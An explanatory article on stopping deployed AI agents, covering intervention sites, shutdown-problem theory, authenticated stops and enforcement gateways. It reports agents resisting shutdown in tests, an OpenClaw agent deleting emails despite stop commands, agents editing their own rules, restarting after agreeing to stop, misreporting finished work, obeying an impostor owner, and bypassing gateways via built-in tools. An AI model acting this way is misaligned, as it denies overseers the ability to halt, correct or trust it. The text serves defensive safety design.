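# Emergency Shutdown and Human Sign-Off for Deployed AI Agents

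## What an AI agent is and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model and a program that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in its output. The model itself only produces text. The program acts on that text using tools, which are outside functions that send an email, make a payment, change a database or run code. A mistaken output can therefore move money or delete records before anyone has read it. The firm that puts the agent to work, called the deployer, takes on this risk, which a firm offering a plain chatbot mostly avoids.

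Deployers have two main safeguards against that risk. An emergency shutdown stops an agent that is already running, and human sign-off holds back a particular action until a person approves it. In public debate, an emergency shutdown is usually called a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term for any means by which an organization can quickly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Much of the difficulty in stopping an agent arises because its parts usually run on machines belonging to several firms, rather than on one device in one place as the word "switch" suggests.

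### How an agent pays an invoice

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Other agents are built around the same loop. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent's program assembles a prompt from the employee's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it over the internet to the servers where the model runs. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, in this case probably to open the invoice. The program opens the file, adds the contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model might next request the supplier's bank details, and then a payment of $4,200 to the account. The program passes the payment to the bank's service and adds the bank's confirmation to the prompt. The model then reports that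 the invoice is paid, and the loop ends. A longer task can take hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user.

At the payment step, the model produces a few lines of text naming a tool and its inputs. The bank acts on this request only because it arrives with a credential (a password, key or token that lets a program use an account). The legal scholar Perez (2026) makes the same point about email in *The Law of Stop*. A model asked to send an email produces a request, and whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the account.

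Some designs move the credential even further from the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, describes a vault that stores credentials outside the environment where the model's code runs. When the model requests a call to an outside service, an intermediary program called a proxy fetches the credential from the vault and makes the call. Neither the model nor the program running the loop ever holds the credential. Anthropic did this to prevent theft, because an earlier design kept credentials in the same container as the code, and an attacker who slipped malicious instructions into the model's input only had to get the model to read the contents of that container. Whoever runs the proxy can also make it refuse a payment.

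The model's request always comes before the program's action, and safeguards belong between the two. An enforcement layer is software or hardware outside the agent that every action must pass through and that can refuse it. In the invoice case, the proxy could be the enforcement layer. A *halt* would mean that the proxy refuses every further call from the invoice agent, or from a chosen group of agents, while the rest carry on. A *global freeze* would stop all the firm's agents from acting, or limit them to a short list of permitted actions such as reading files. *Sign-off* applies only to particular actions. A rule picks out the $4,200 payment because of its size, and the proxy holds it until a person approves that amount to that account. A *trigger* is whatever sets off a halt or a freeze, such as a person's decision or a spending threshold.

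When an employee types "stop" into the chat, the program adds the word to the prompt, and the model's next output may or may not comply. A halt instead acts on the program itself, which is conventional software. If someone revokes the bank credential, closes the account or cuts the connection, the payment fails regardless of what text the model produces.

### Six places to intervene

The proxy is only one of the places where someone could stop an agent. Perez identifies six. Control of these sites is divided among several parties, and a halt at any one site leaves something unaffected.

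| Site | What a halt there stops | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions already issued, which may still go through | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent's use of that tool | Retries, substitute tools and other routes | Deployer |
| The program's server | The loop, on that machine | The model, which still answers other callers; the program can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
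| The model's servers | Answers to requests | The program, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| Compute hardware | Access to the processors | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | Equipment at that location | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere; the logs may be corrupted | Utility or data center |

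The tool interface is the obvious place to stop the invoice agent, because revoking one credential stops the payments and leaves the agent's harmless work alone. However, an agent blocked from using one tool may get the same result through another. Bolin notes, for example, that the sandbox in Codex, which limits file and network access, applies only to the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that users connect from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

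Killing the program on its server may not stop an agent's work unless the operator also disables recovery. Anthropic built its service so that work survives the loss of any one part. The session log is stored outside the program that runs the loop, so if that program crashes, a new copy can read the log and resume from the last recorded event. If the container in which the agent's code runs fails, the program reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and a new container can replace it. This is useful for long tasks, but a deliberate kill may trigger the same recovery.

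The model provider's two sites have the opposite problem of being too broad. Shutting down the model's servers cuts off every other customer who relies on them, yet the program at the deployer's end keeps running. That program may also be able to use another provider. In Codex, the address of the model service is a configuration setting that can point to any service with a compatible interface.

Hardware controls are mostly still proposals. Interviewed by Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building a keep-alive signal into each data-center chip, which would stop operating unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Perez points out that such schemes reverse the usual default, because operation ends unless someone renews it. Their value then depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence.

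Cutting the power is the shutdown method the public most readily imagines, but the evidence for it is poor. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) places it last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the costliest. When the grid connection failed in two recent events, on-site backup supplies kept data centers running. The right building may also be hard to find. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host a runaway agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those needed to train its model.

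The ladder starts with detection, followed by network disconnection and credential revocation, shutdown of the model, shutdown of the facility, compelled network disconnection and then the grid. It is an order of escalation, whereas Perez warns against reading the six sites as a shutdown sequence. Colgan and colleagues also include the internet carriers and exchanges that link data centers, and note that disconnection fails if a single path is missed. Perez does not list these separately and accepts that the six sites are not exhaustive. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 revealed another site, the shared software repository through which a group of agents passed messages.

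A third scheme, from Feldgoise and colleagues, sorts interventions by level, from physical infrastructure up to software and communications. At each level, an "intervention owner" has technical control of the mechanism but need not be the technology's developer or owner. Each level also offers narrow and broad interventions. A network operator can block one address or sever many connections, and a data center can disconnect one chip or all of them. Broader interventions cause more collateral disruption, so the choice depends on the incident. Blocking an address or withdrawing access may be enough against a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has left a contained environment without its deployer's knowledge may call for several broad interventions at once, with more coordination among intervention owners.

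Feldgoise and colleagues want practical questions answered before anyone gives such an order: where the incident originates, which is the least disruptive intervention that will halt it, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. A competent deployer could settle all of these in advance for the invoice agent, but there may be no ready answer to any of them for an agent at large on unknown machines. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, while a global one would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

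Halting an agent at any of these sites does not undo what it has already done. If it has paid the wrong account, the money stays there, and sent messages, placed orders and altered records also remain, including records in the deployer's own systems. Perez calls this the blind spot of stop. An action may also be in flight, meaning that the program has issued it but it has not finished when the halt takes effect. For example, a bank may hold a payment instruction that it will complete an hour later. A halt limits further damage, but only a check beforehand helps with an action that nobody can reverse, which is the reason to have sign-off as well as a shutdown.

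### Older emergency stops

Engineers faced most of these problems before AI agents existed. Perez divides the history into four paradigms of interruption. The main examples of the first three are the escalator, the process plant and the railway, and the fourth is agentic AI.

The red stop button beside an escalator is a simple case because the hazard is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override all other functions. But the button only works if someone presses it. At Davis station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later.

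A dead man's switch can stop a machine without anyone pressing a stop button. A train driver holds down a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. The switch can fail if something other than an alert driver keeps the pedal down. Near Waterfall, Australia, in 2003, a driver died at the controls and his slumped body held the pedal in place. Many trains now also require the driver to respond at regular intervals. Nitzberg's keep-alive signal for chips works on the same principle as the dead man's switch.

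Stopping a chemical plant can be dangerous because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, so the shutdown has to follow a set order. An automatic system of sensors, control logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold, and in a common design a loss of power or signal has the same effect. Such a system depends on detection. In 2014 a gas release killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, where the control room had received several alarms and misread them. The system can also be attacked. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant written to reprogram the safety controllers. Stopping an AI agent also raises the question of order, because its scheduled tasks and the instructions it has already sent remain after it halts.

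Railways had to learn that stopping one machine changes what is safe for the others. When a train stalled, the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the rear guard to go back at least three-quarters of a mile to lay detonators, small charges that exploded under the wheels of the next train. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. On current carriages, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or go on to a platform where people can get out safely.

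### What agents add

An agent can present all these difficulties together. A stop may have to be safe, well ordered and coordinated. It may also have to be authenticated, because a system that obeys any plausible stop command is easy to hijack. Perez does not strictly rank the four paradigms, because the plant and the railway are hard in different ways, but regards agentic AI as the hardest for two reasons.

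One difficulty in stopping an agent is that control is divided. The model's developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agentic system. Containing the Conficker worm, which spread from late 2008, similarly required antivirus vendors, domain registries and service providers to cooperate voluntarily, and one participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The problem is probably milder for a firm halting its own agent. If every tool call passes through a layer that the deployer controls, the deployer can stop further actions without help from the model provider or the cloud operator. That condition is hard to meet, and it fails once the agent has a route or a credential that the deployer does not know about.

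The system can also anticipate being stopped. A train resists stopping only through momentum, and a reaction only through thermodynamics, but a capable model can make plans that account for the mechanism meant to halt it. It can also distort the evidence a person would use to decide whether to halt it. This has happened in experiments with stylized dilemmas, which Perez reads as proof that the behavior is possible, but not as evidence of how common it is in ordinary use. Because a plan has no effect until the program executes it, Perez argues for placing the stop in controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass.

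## Why a stop cannot rely on the agent's cooperation

Deployers would have less need for external controls if they could count on an agent to stop when asked. Researchers have tried to describe such an agent mathematically since at least 2015. They start from the argument that an agent pursuing almost any goal will fail if someone switches it off too early, so avoiding shutdown becomes a step toward the goal, even if nobody programmed in a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell condensed this argument into the remark "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In this literature, an agent "prefers" something if it acts as though it did.

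### Deferring to a human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The agent is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait, which lets the human press the switch. The agent aims to do what is best for the human, but it does not know U, only the probabilities it assigns to U's possible values.

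Suppose the human knows U and never errs. The human then allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the probability-weighted average. Without the human, the agent must make one choice for all cases, which is worth at most max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than this, and it is worth strictly more whenever the agent gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

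In this example, a payment by the invoice agent is worth +10 if the invoice is genuine and −20 if it is forged, and switching off is worth 0. If the invoice has a 60% chance of being genuine, paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while waiting for a human who always judges correctly has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the chance is 98% but the human judges wrongly 20% of the time, paying at once has an expected value of 9.4. Waiting has an expected value of only 0.98 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.2 × 20, or about 7.8, because the human blocks a fifth of the genuine payments. An agent whose only goal is to serve the human then does better by paying without waiting for the human's decision.

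| Chance the invoice is genuine | Pay at once | Switch off | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 0 | 9.8 | 7.8 |

At 60%, waiting remains the best choice until the human errs about 43% of the time. At 98%, the limit is about 4%. The flat error rate is a simplification, since the human in the paper errs less often when more is at stake. For that human, and for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

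σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrides the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions track U. The second term is what the agent would lose if the human pressed the switch at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger an off switch.

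An agent therefore defers only if it aims to serve the human's interests but is unsure what they are, and if the human judges well. Designers cannot simply increase the agent's uncertainty, because an agent that is less sure than the evidence warrants delivers less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. If the agent had another source, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide.

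Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) works out the agent's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) lets the human and the agent have different information. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the result, private information can lead even an agent with the right aims to resist shutdown. An invoice agent that has read a contract its approver has never seen is in roughly this position.

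### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can acquire a reason to avoid interruption even if its designers specified the task correctly. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is caught outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. This gives the robot more incentive to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside. Another robot might learn to avoid interruption by disabling its shutdown button.

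"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behavior rather than as part of the task. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as if there will be no more.

Whether a learning algorithm is safely interruptible depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action available next. This sum is the same whether the agent then takes that best action or an operator forces a different one, so Q-learning is safely interruptible. A related method called Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually comes next, forced or not, so interruptions affect its estimates. In one example, the best course is worth 2 without interruptions and an alternative is worth 1.8. Once interruptions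 succeed at least half the time, the value of the best course falls below 1.75 and Sarsa learns to choose the alternative. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change, which is to update using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state forever. To allow this exploration, the button must sometimes fail while the agent is learning, and its chance of working approaches certainty only in the long run. No deployer would want an emergency stop that behaves this way. The problem does not arise if the agent finishes learning before deployment.

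The results also do not extend to every kind of learner. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behavior directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups policy-gradient methods, a family of policy-search methods, with Sarsa as unsafe unless modified. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so Q-learning's good behavior gives little assurance about current agents. When several agents learn together, interruptions may also change the joint behavior they learn, a problem that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses.

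### Preferences about the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers agents that have finished training. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero is easy to shut down because it does not know it can be shut down and could not prevent it. Thornley's three theorems concern agents that know about the button and can interfere with it.

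In the setting of the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose it expects a 30% chance of a press if it does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent one and 90% if it tries to cause one, and its choice affects nothing else. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers a press. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options are available, and that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices.

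The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between shutting down and staying on. According to the Second Theorem, however, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference. Suppose an agent whose goal is to pay invoices is exactly indifferent between shutting down now and paying ten more. If it could pay eleven, it would prefer to stay on. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that can persist despite such small improvements. An agent with the right gaps would still have no preference if it could pay the eleventh invoice.

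Under the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button later, and the more patient it is, the greater the loss it will accept. Long tasks also require patience, so Thornley sees a trade-off between patience and the ability to shut an agent down.

Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to solutions. To be sure that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone, a designer must be sure the agent violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, the designer can ask whether training could produce a useful agent that violates it, and whether the violation would help. On a first look, Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

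*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how far a related argument, that agents' goals lead them to preserve themselves, supports fears of catastrophe. For those fears to follow, agents with many different goals would have to avoid shutdown in the particular situations where their actions would lead to catastrophe, not just in many situations. The objection matters less to a deployer, who has a problem if an agent evades a halt even once during a payment run.

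### Ranking the stop command first

One response is to make obeying the stop command worth more to the agent than any task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows why a finite bonus for compliance fails: a long enough list of tasks outweighs it. Suppose compliance is worth 100 points and each paid invoice 10. An agent with eleven invoices left can earn 110 points by evading the stop. An infinite bonus also fails, because every option that includes compliance then has infinite value, and the agent cannot rank a task done well above one done badly.

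The proposed solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which each option gets two scores and the second matters only when the first is tied. The first score is 1 if the agent complies with the human's current command and 0 if it does not. The second is the value of the task. An option scored (1, 10) therefore beats one scored (0, 1,000,000) but loses to one scored (1, 20). An agent also gets 0 on the first score if it shuts itself down when the human wants it to keep running.

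The result assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that it knows the human's command, and that the human's preference about shutdown is independent of the task. Benavoli and colleagues also expect the agent to operate where it can be stopped safely, as when a qualified pilot can take over from an autopilot. They advise designers to build the ranking in rather than have the agent learn it from examples of human choices, which is unreliable. If the data do not record which command applied, and most examples favor staying on, the agent learns to block shutdowns. They leave open how to build the ranking in, which is a serious gap for language models because their behavior comes largely from training on examples.

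Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses a lexicographic ranking to make an agent *corrigible*, meaning that it permits shutdown and correction. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent may obey every stop command and still do harm before one arrives.

### Agents that aim to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops an idea that others had also explored, which is to make shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal. An agent too weak to reach its off switch would do the useful work, while one strong enough to be dangerous would turn itself off. Such an agent tries by design to cause its own shutdown, which Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules out.

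Conitzer proposes taking an agent whose primary goal is to be shut down and putting it inside two nested sandboxes, with the off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying capability can quickly escape it and reach the switch. For example, the designers could set up a public website and shut the agent down as soon as it visits. An agent that gained unrestricted access to the web could then achieve its primary goal at once, before it had any reason to use the web for something else.

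An informal theorem states that nobody will ever create a dangerous agent if four assumptions hold:

- For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers finish testing an agent between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That agent immediately escapes and presses the switch.
- Developers then stop building stronger agents.

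Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and uses them to show how hard a foolproof setup would be. Developers might keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get more work out of the agent, which would defeat the sandbox's purpose. The agent might delay its shutdown to make success more certain, and change much in the world in the meantime. A firm might come to depend on an agent that one day finds the way out of the sandbox. The proposal also needs an agent that pursues the goal it receives. Conitzer points out that a language model's prompt is only one influence on its output, and that training to "always complete all objectives given" might lead it to finish the second goal first.

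### Typed stops and false stops

Perez judges that engineers have made real progress on keeping agents from resisting a stop but do not yet have a robust solution. In stylized tests by Schlatter and colleagues, which Benavoli and colleagues cite, several leading models sometimes acted against a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

An agent can also keep running after a stop command without any strategy for resisting it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email inbox to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that links a model to a user's accounts. She told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test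 inbox, but on her larger main inbox it began deleting emails and continued despite her stop commands. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended it there.

The accounts all go back to Yue, but they differ on the damage. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. If so, the model was working from a prompt that no longer contained the order to wait. Her typed stops relied on the same program and model to act on them, whereas ending the program on its host did not. The agent later apologized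 and promised that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but another compaction could erase that promise.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons not to rely on an agent's word. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing OpenClaw agents for weaknesses. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines with email, chat and command-line access. They could edit the files containing their own operating instructions, so an agent could change any rule about stopping that was kept there. By default, OpenClaw also prompts each agent every 30 minutes to check for work, and an agent that has agreed to stop may start again at the next prompt. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine contradicted them. A deployer therefore has to confirm a halt from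 outside the agent.

The study also recorded the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down for someone posing as its owner. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. Their study was exploratory and gives no failure rate, but one case is enough to show that a stop command can be an attack. For example, someone planning to defraud a firm might first tell its fraud-detection agent to stop. A lexicographic ranking that puts the stop command above everything else would not help, because the agent would also obey a forged command unless something checks who sent it.

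Stop commands therefore need authentication, a check that the sender is authorized to give them. The agent that Orseau and Armstrong described in 2016 can be interrupted only in the ways its designers specify, which could include a digitally signed message. The enforcement layer should run the check, so that a persuasive message to the model cannot get a false identity accepted. Authentication can delay a genuine stop, because the agent keeps working while an operator looks for the right key. For the invoice agent, a false halt means some late payments and a delayed genuine halt may mean lost money, so the deployer should let many people stop it with a quick check. The fraud-detection agent needs a stricter check, because an attacker would want to halt it.

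## The enforcement layer that the agent cannot switch off

A signed stop command is useful only if the agent cannot bypass the software that checks it. The same is true of spending limits, sign-off rules and every other control in the enforcement layer. Computer security has had a design for this kind of control since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force faced a similar problem with human users.

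### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them would write their own programs for it. Controlling who could log in would not stop a malicious user who already had legitimate access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described an expert panel's proposed solution, the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do.

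The enforcement mechanism has to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. If a user can alter it, its checks are worthless. If some programs are allowed to skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. If it is too large to analyze, nobody can establish that it works in every case.

Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output. The supervisor mostly ran with the memory check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the mechanism, it and its supporting software ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several penetration exercises had already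 succeeded against GCOS III. Anderson also gave little weight to such exercises as proof of security, because the state of a system is still unknown after a team fails to break in.

Later standards kept these requirements. Kleidermacher and Wolf, in *MILS Virtualization for Integrated Modular Avionics*, describe a high-assurance aircraft system as non-bypassable, evaluatable, always-on and tamperproof. They say evaluators can assess a component of about 5,000 lines of code to the highest level. CCDB's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) for smart cards and similar devices* (2014), a supporting document for the Common Criteria certification scheme, defines a security function as non-bypassable if it is always invoked and cannot be circumvented. Developers have to show that no undocumented path leads around the function and that no documented interface can defeat it.

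The smart-card document treats bypassing and tampering as separate problems. For an AI agent, "non-bypassable" has to cover both, because an agent that can edit the layer's rules doesn't need to bypass it. The document also requires a secure start-up, in which no function is available until its protection is active. Together, these requirements set four conditions on a deployment.

| Requirement | Condition on an agent deployment | Example of failure |
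|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Every action by the agent, or by anything it starts, passes through the layer | A built-in command tool runs without contacting the layer |
| Tamper-proof | The agent has no means of changing the layer's code, rules, halt settings or logs | An agent that maintains servers can edit the layer's configuration |
| Small enough to verify | The part that refuses actions is short, conventional software | Every refusal depends on a language model's judgment |
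| Secure start-up | The agent cannot act until the layer is running | After a restart, the agent's network connection opens before the rules load |

Few organizations have to meet the original three requirements. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's control catalog, repeats them almost word for word. It lists the control in none of the standard baselines, not even the one for high-impact systems.

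Many current guardrails for agents also fail the first two requirements. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) points out that they often run as a library inside the agent's own process. Other code in that process has the same privileges as the library, so it can skip the check or undo the result. The enforcement layer therefore has to run somewhere the agent's process cannot reach, such as the operating system's kernel or another machine.

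### One payment through a gateway

An enforcement layer that runs on another machine is usually a gateway, a service that sits between agents and their tools. When the invoice agent requests the $4,200 payment, the gateway first establishes which agent is asking and on whose behalf. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that requires a signature on every message from a user. The signature covers the user, the session, the message, the time and a single-use random number. By default, the gateway rejects a message whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds off. The agent's program must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to each tool call, so a line in an invoice that claims to come from the finance director carries no authority. A forged invoice could still mislead the agent into making a payment that the employee is entitled to make.

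The gateway then looks up the policy for this agent, this tool and these inputs. The tool's name is not enough because the inputs can make a routine command harmful. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program run. Setting the number to zero takes the service down. For a payment, the rules would cover the amount and the receiving account.

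The halt flag is a stored value that marks an agent, a group of agents or all agents as halted. Son's gateway checks for a system-wide lockdown before anything else, then checks a kill switch soon after. Both checks come before a slower one by a language model, so a halt does not depend on that model's judgment. In the invoice case, the gateway should read the flag again immediately before it sends the payment, because someone may have set it since the earlier checks.

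The gateway now allows the payment, holds it for sign-off or refuses it. *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents at the boundary of the host machine, requires the monitor to report any refusal to the agent. Otherwise the invoice agent might mark the supplier as paid.

Finally, the gateway logs the decision. In Kodathala's design, each log entry includes a digest calculated from the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the digest in the next one. Someone who can rewrite the whole database can recalculate every digest, and a reviewer can detect that tampering only by comparing the latest digest with a copy kept elsewhere.

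Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. Without the gateway, the models with complete results refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack succeeded. On a separate set of banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served an attacker, but also one legitimate first-time payment. These results apply only to calls that reach the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without contacting the gateway.

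### Credentials and network routes

By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns a verdict, and the agent's program then runs the tool. If that program has the bank key, it can still make a payment that the gateway refused. If the gateway holds the key and sends the payment itself, a refusal blocks the payment no matter what the agent's program does. Anthropic built its credential vault to prevent theft, but keeping keys out of the agent's program also makes a halt enforceable.

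Keeping the key away from the agent also limits what can go wrong after a halt. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) observe in *CapSeal* that an agent with direct access to a key can both use it and reveal it. Stopping the agent does not disable a copy of the key that has already leaked.

Direct access to keys is still common. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, found that many agent frameworks instruct developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables, which are settings that a running program can read. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, describes an audit that found keys in start-up scripts, in project settings and in configuration files that any user of the machine could open. The design places a proxy beside each agent, similar to Anthropic's, that also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. An attacker who takes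 over the agent can then use the proxy only within those limits.

The proxy must also control where it sends a key. The vault in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) adds each credential only to requests to the one host recorded for that service. A vault without this restriction could send a bank key to any address the agent names.

Withholding keys doesn't stop an agent from reaching services that need none, or from using a key it finds in a file or an email, so the network must also block direct connections. Narasimha's design lets an agent contact only the gateway, the model's servers and the service that translates host names into addresses. The model provider still receives everything in the agent's prompt, so confidential data can leave by that route.

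Agents that write and run code are harder to monitor because, as *Kairos* explains, a tool-call monitor detects only the actions an agent declares. One permitted call to run a script may contain hundreds of file and network operations. *Kairos* therefore places its monitor on the host's input and output channels. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and blocks the harmful ones while the rest of the script continues.

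These lower-level monitors cover more routes but have less information about what an operation means. A monitor that detects data going to the bank's address may not be able to tell a $42 payment from a $4,200 one. An agent that runs code and pays invoices probably needs a low-level monitor to confine its code and a gateway to apply the payment rules.

### Two reference architectures

Two detailed designs from 2026 combine such controls. One, by Narasimha, covers agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines. It assumes that an attacker has complete control of the agent.

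Suppose an online shop's checkout service starts producing errors, and the agent proposes restarting it. The gateway classifies a restart in the live system as an action that needs approval and suspends the call. Once an engineer approves the call, the gateway forwards it to a tool server, which holds the necessary credential. The tool server sends the change to the Kubernetes API server, which receives all changes to the system and applies a second set of rules. Those rules forbid agents from deleting programs, reducing them to zero copies or changing the system's own control components.

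To stop the agent, an operator runs one rehearsed procedure that revokes its identity, shuts down its running copies, cuts its network access and ends its gateway sessions. Narasimha argues that revoking the identity is enough even if the program keeps running, because all of its routes pass through controls that check identity.

A deployer could easily leave a gap in the second set of rules. The example printed in the paper applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the system, but the tool servers make the changes, and they have separate accounts. Narasimha's list of components does extend the rules to the tool servers, but a deployer who copied only the printed example would have a backup check that missed changes made through the agent's normal route. Narasimha names inconsistency among the many policies as a remaining risk. The evaluation consists of a coverage table and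 four attack scenarios worked through on paper, with no measurements of attack success, delay or cost.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) focuses more on sequences of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to email people outside the firm, but doing one after the other leaks the document. Kodathala acknowledges that a gateway judging each call separately can miss this. In Tallam's design, a single component called the reasoning plane makes every decision, taking into account the agent's plan, what it has already done in the session and who delegated the task. Four other planes, for the network, identity, data and the machine running the agent, carry out the decision using the firm's existing security tools.

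The design fails closed, so an action does not go ahead if any plane that must act first cannot do its part. The policy may let another plane finish later and reverse the action if something goes wrong, but a deployer could not use that option for a payment that the bank will not return.

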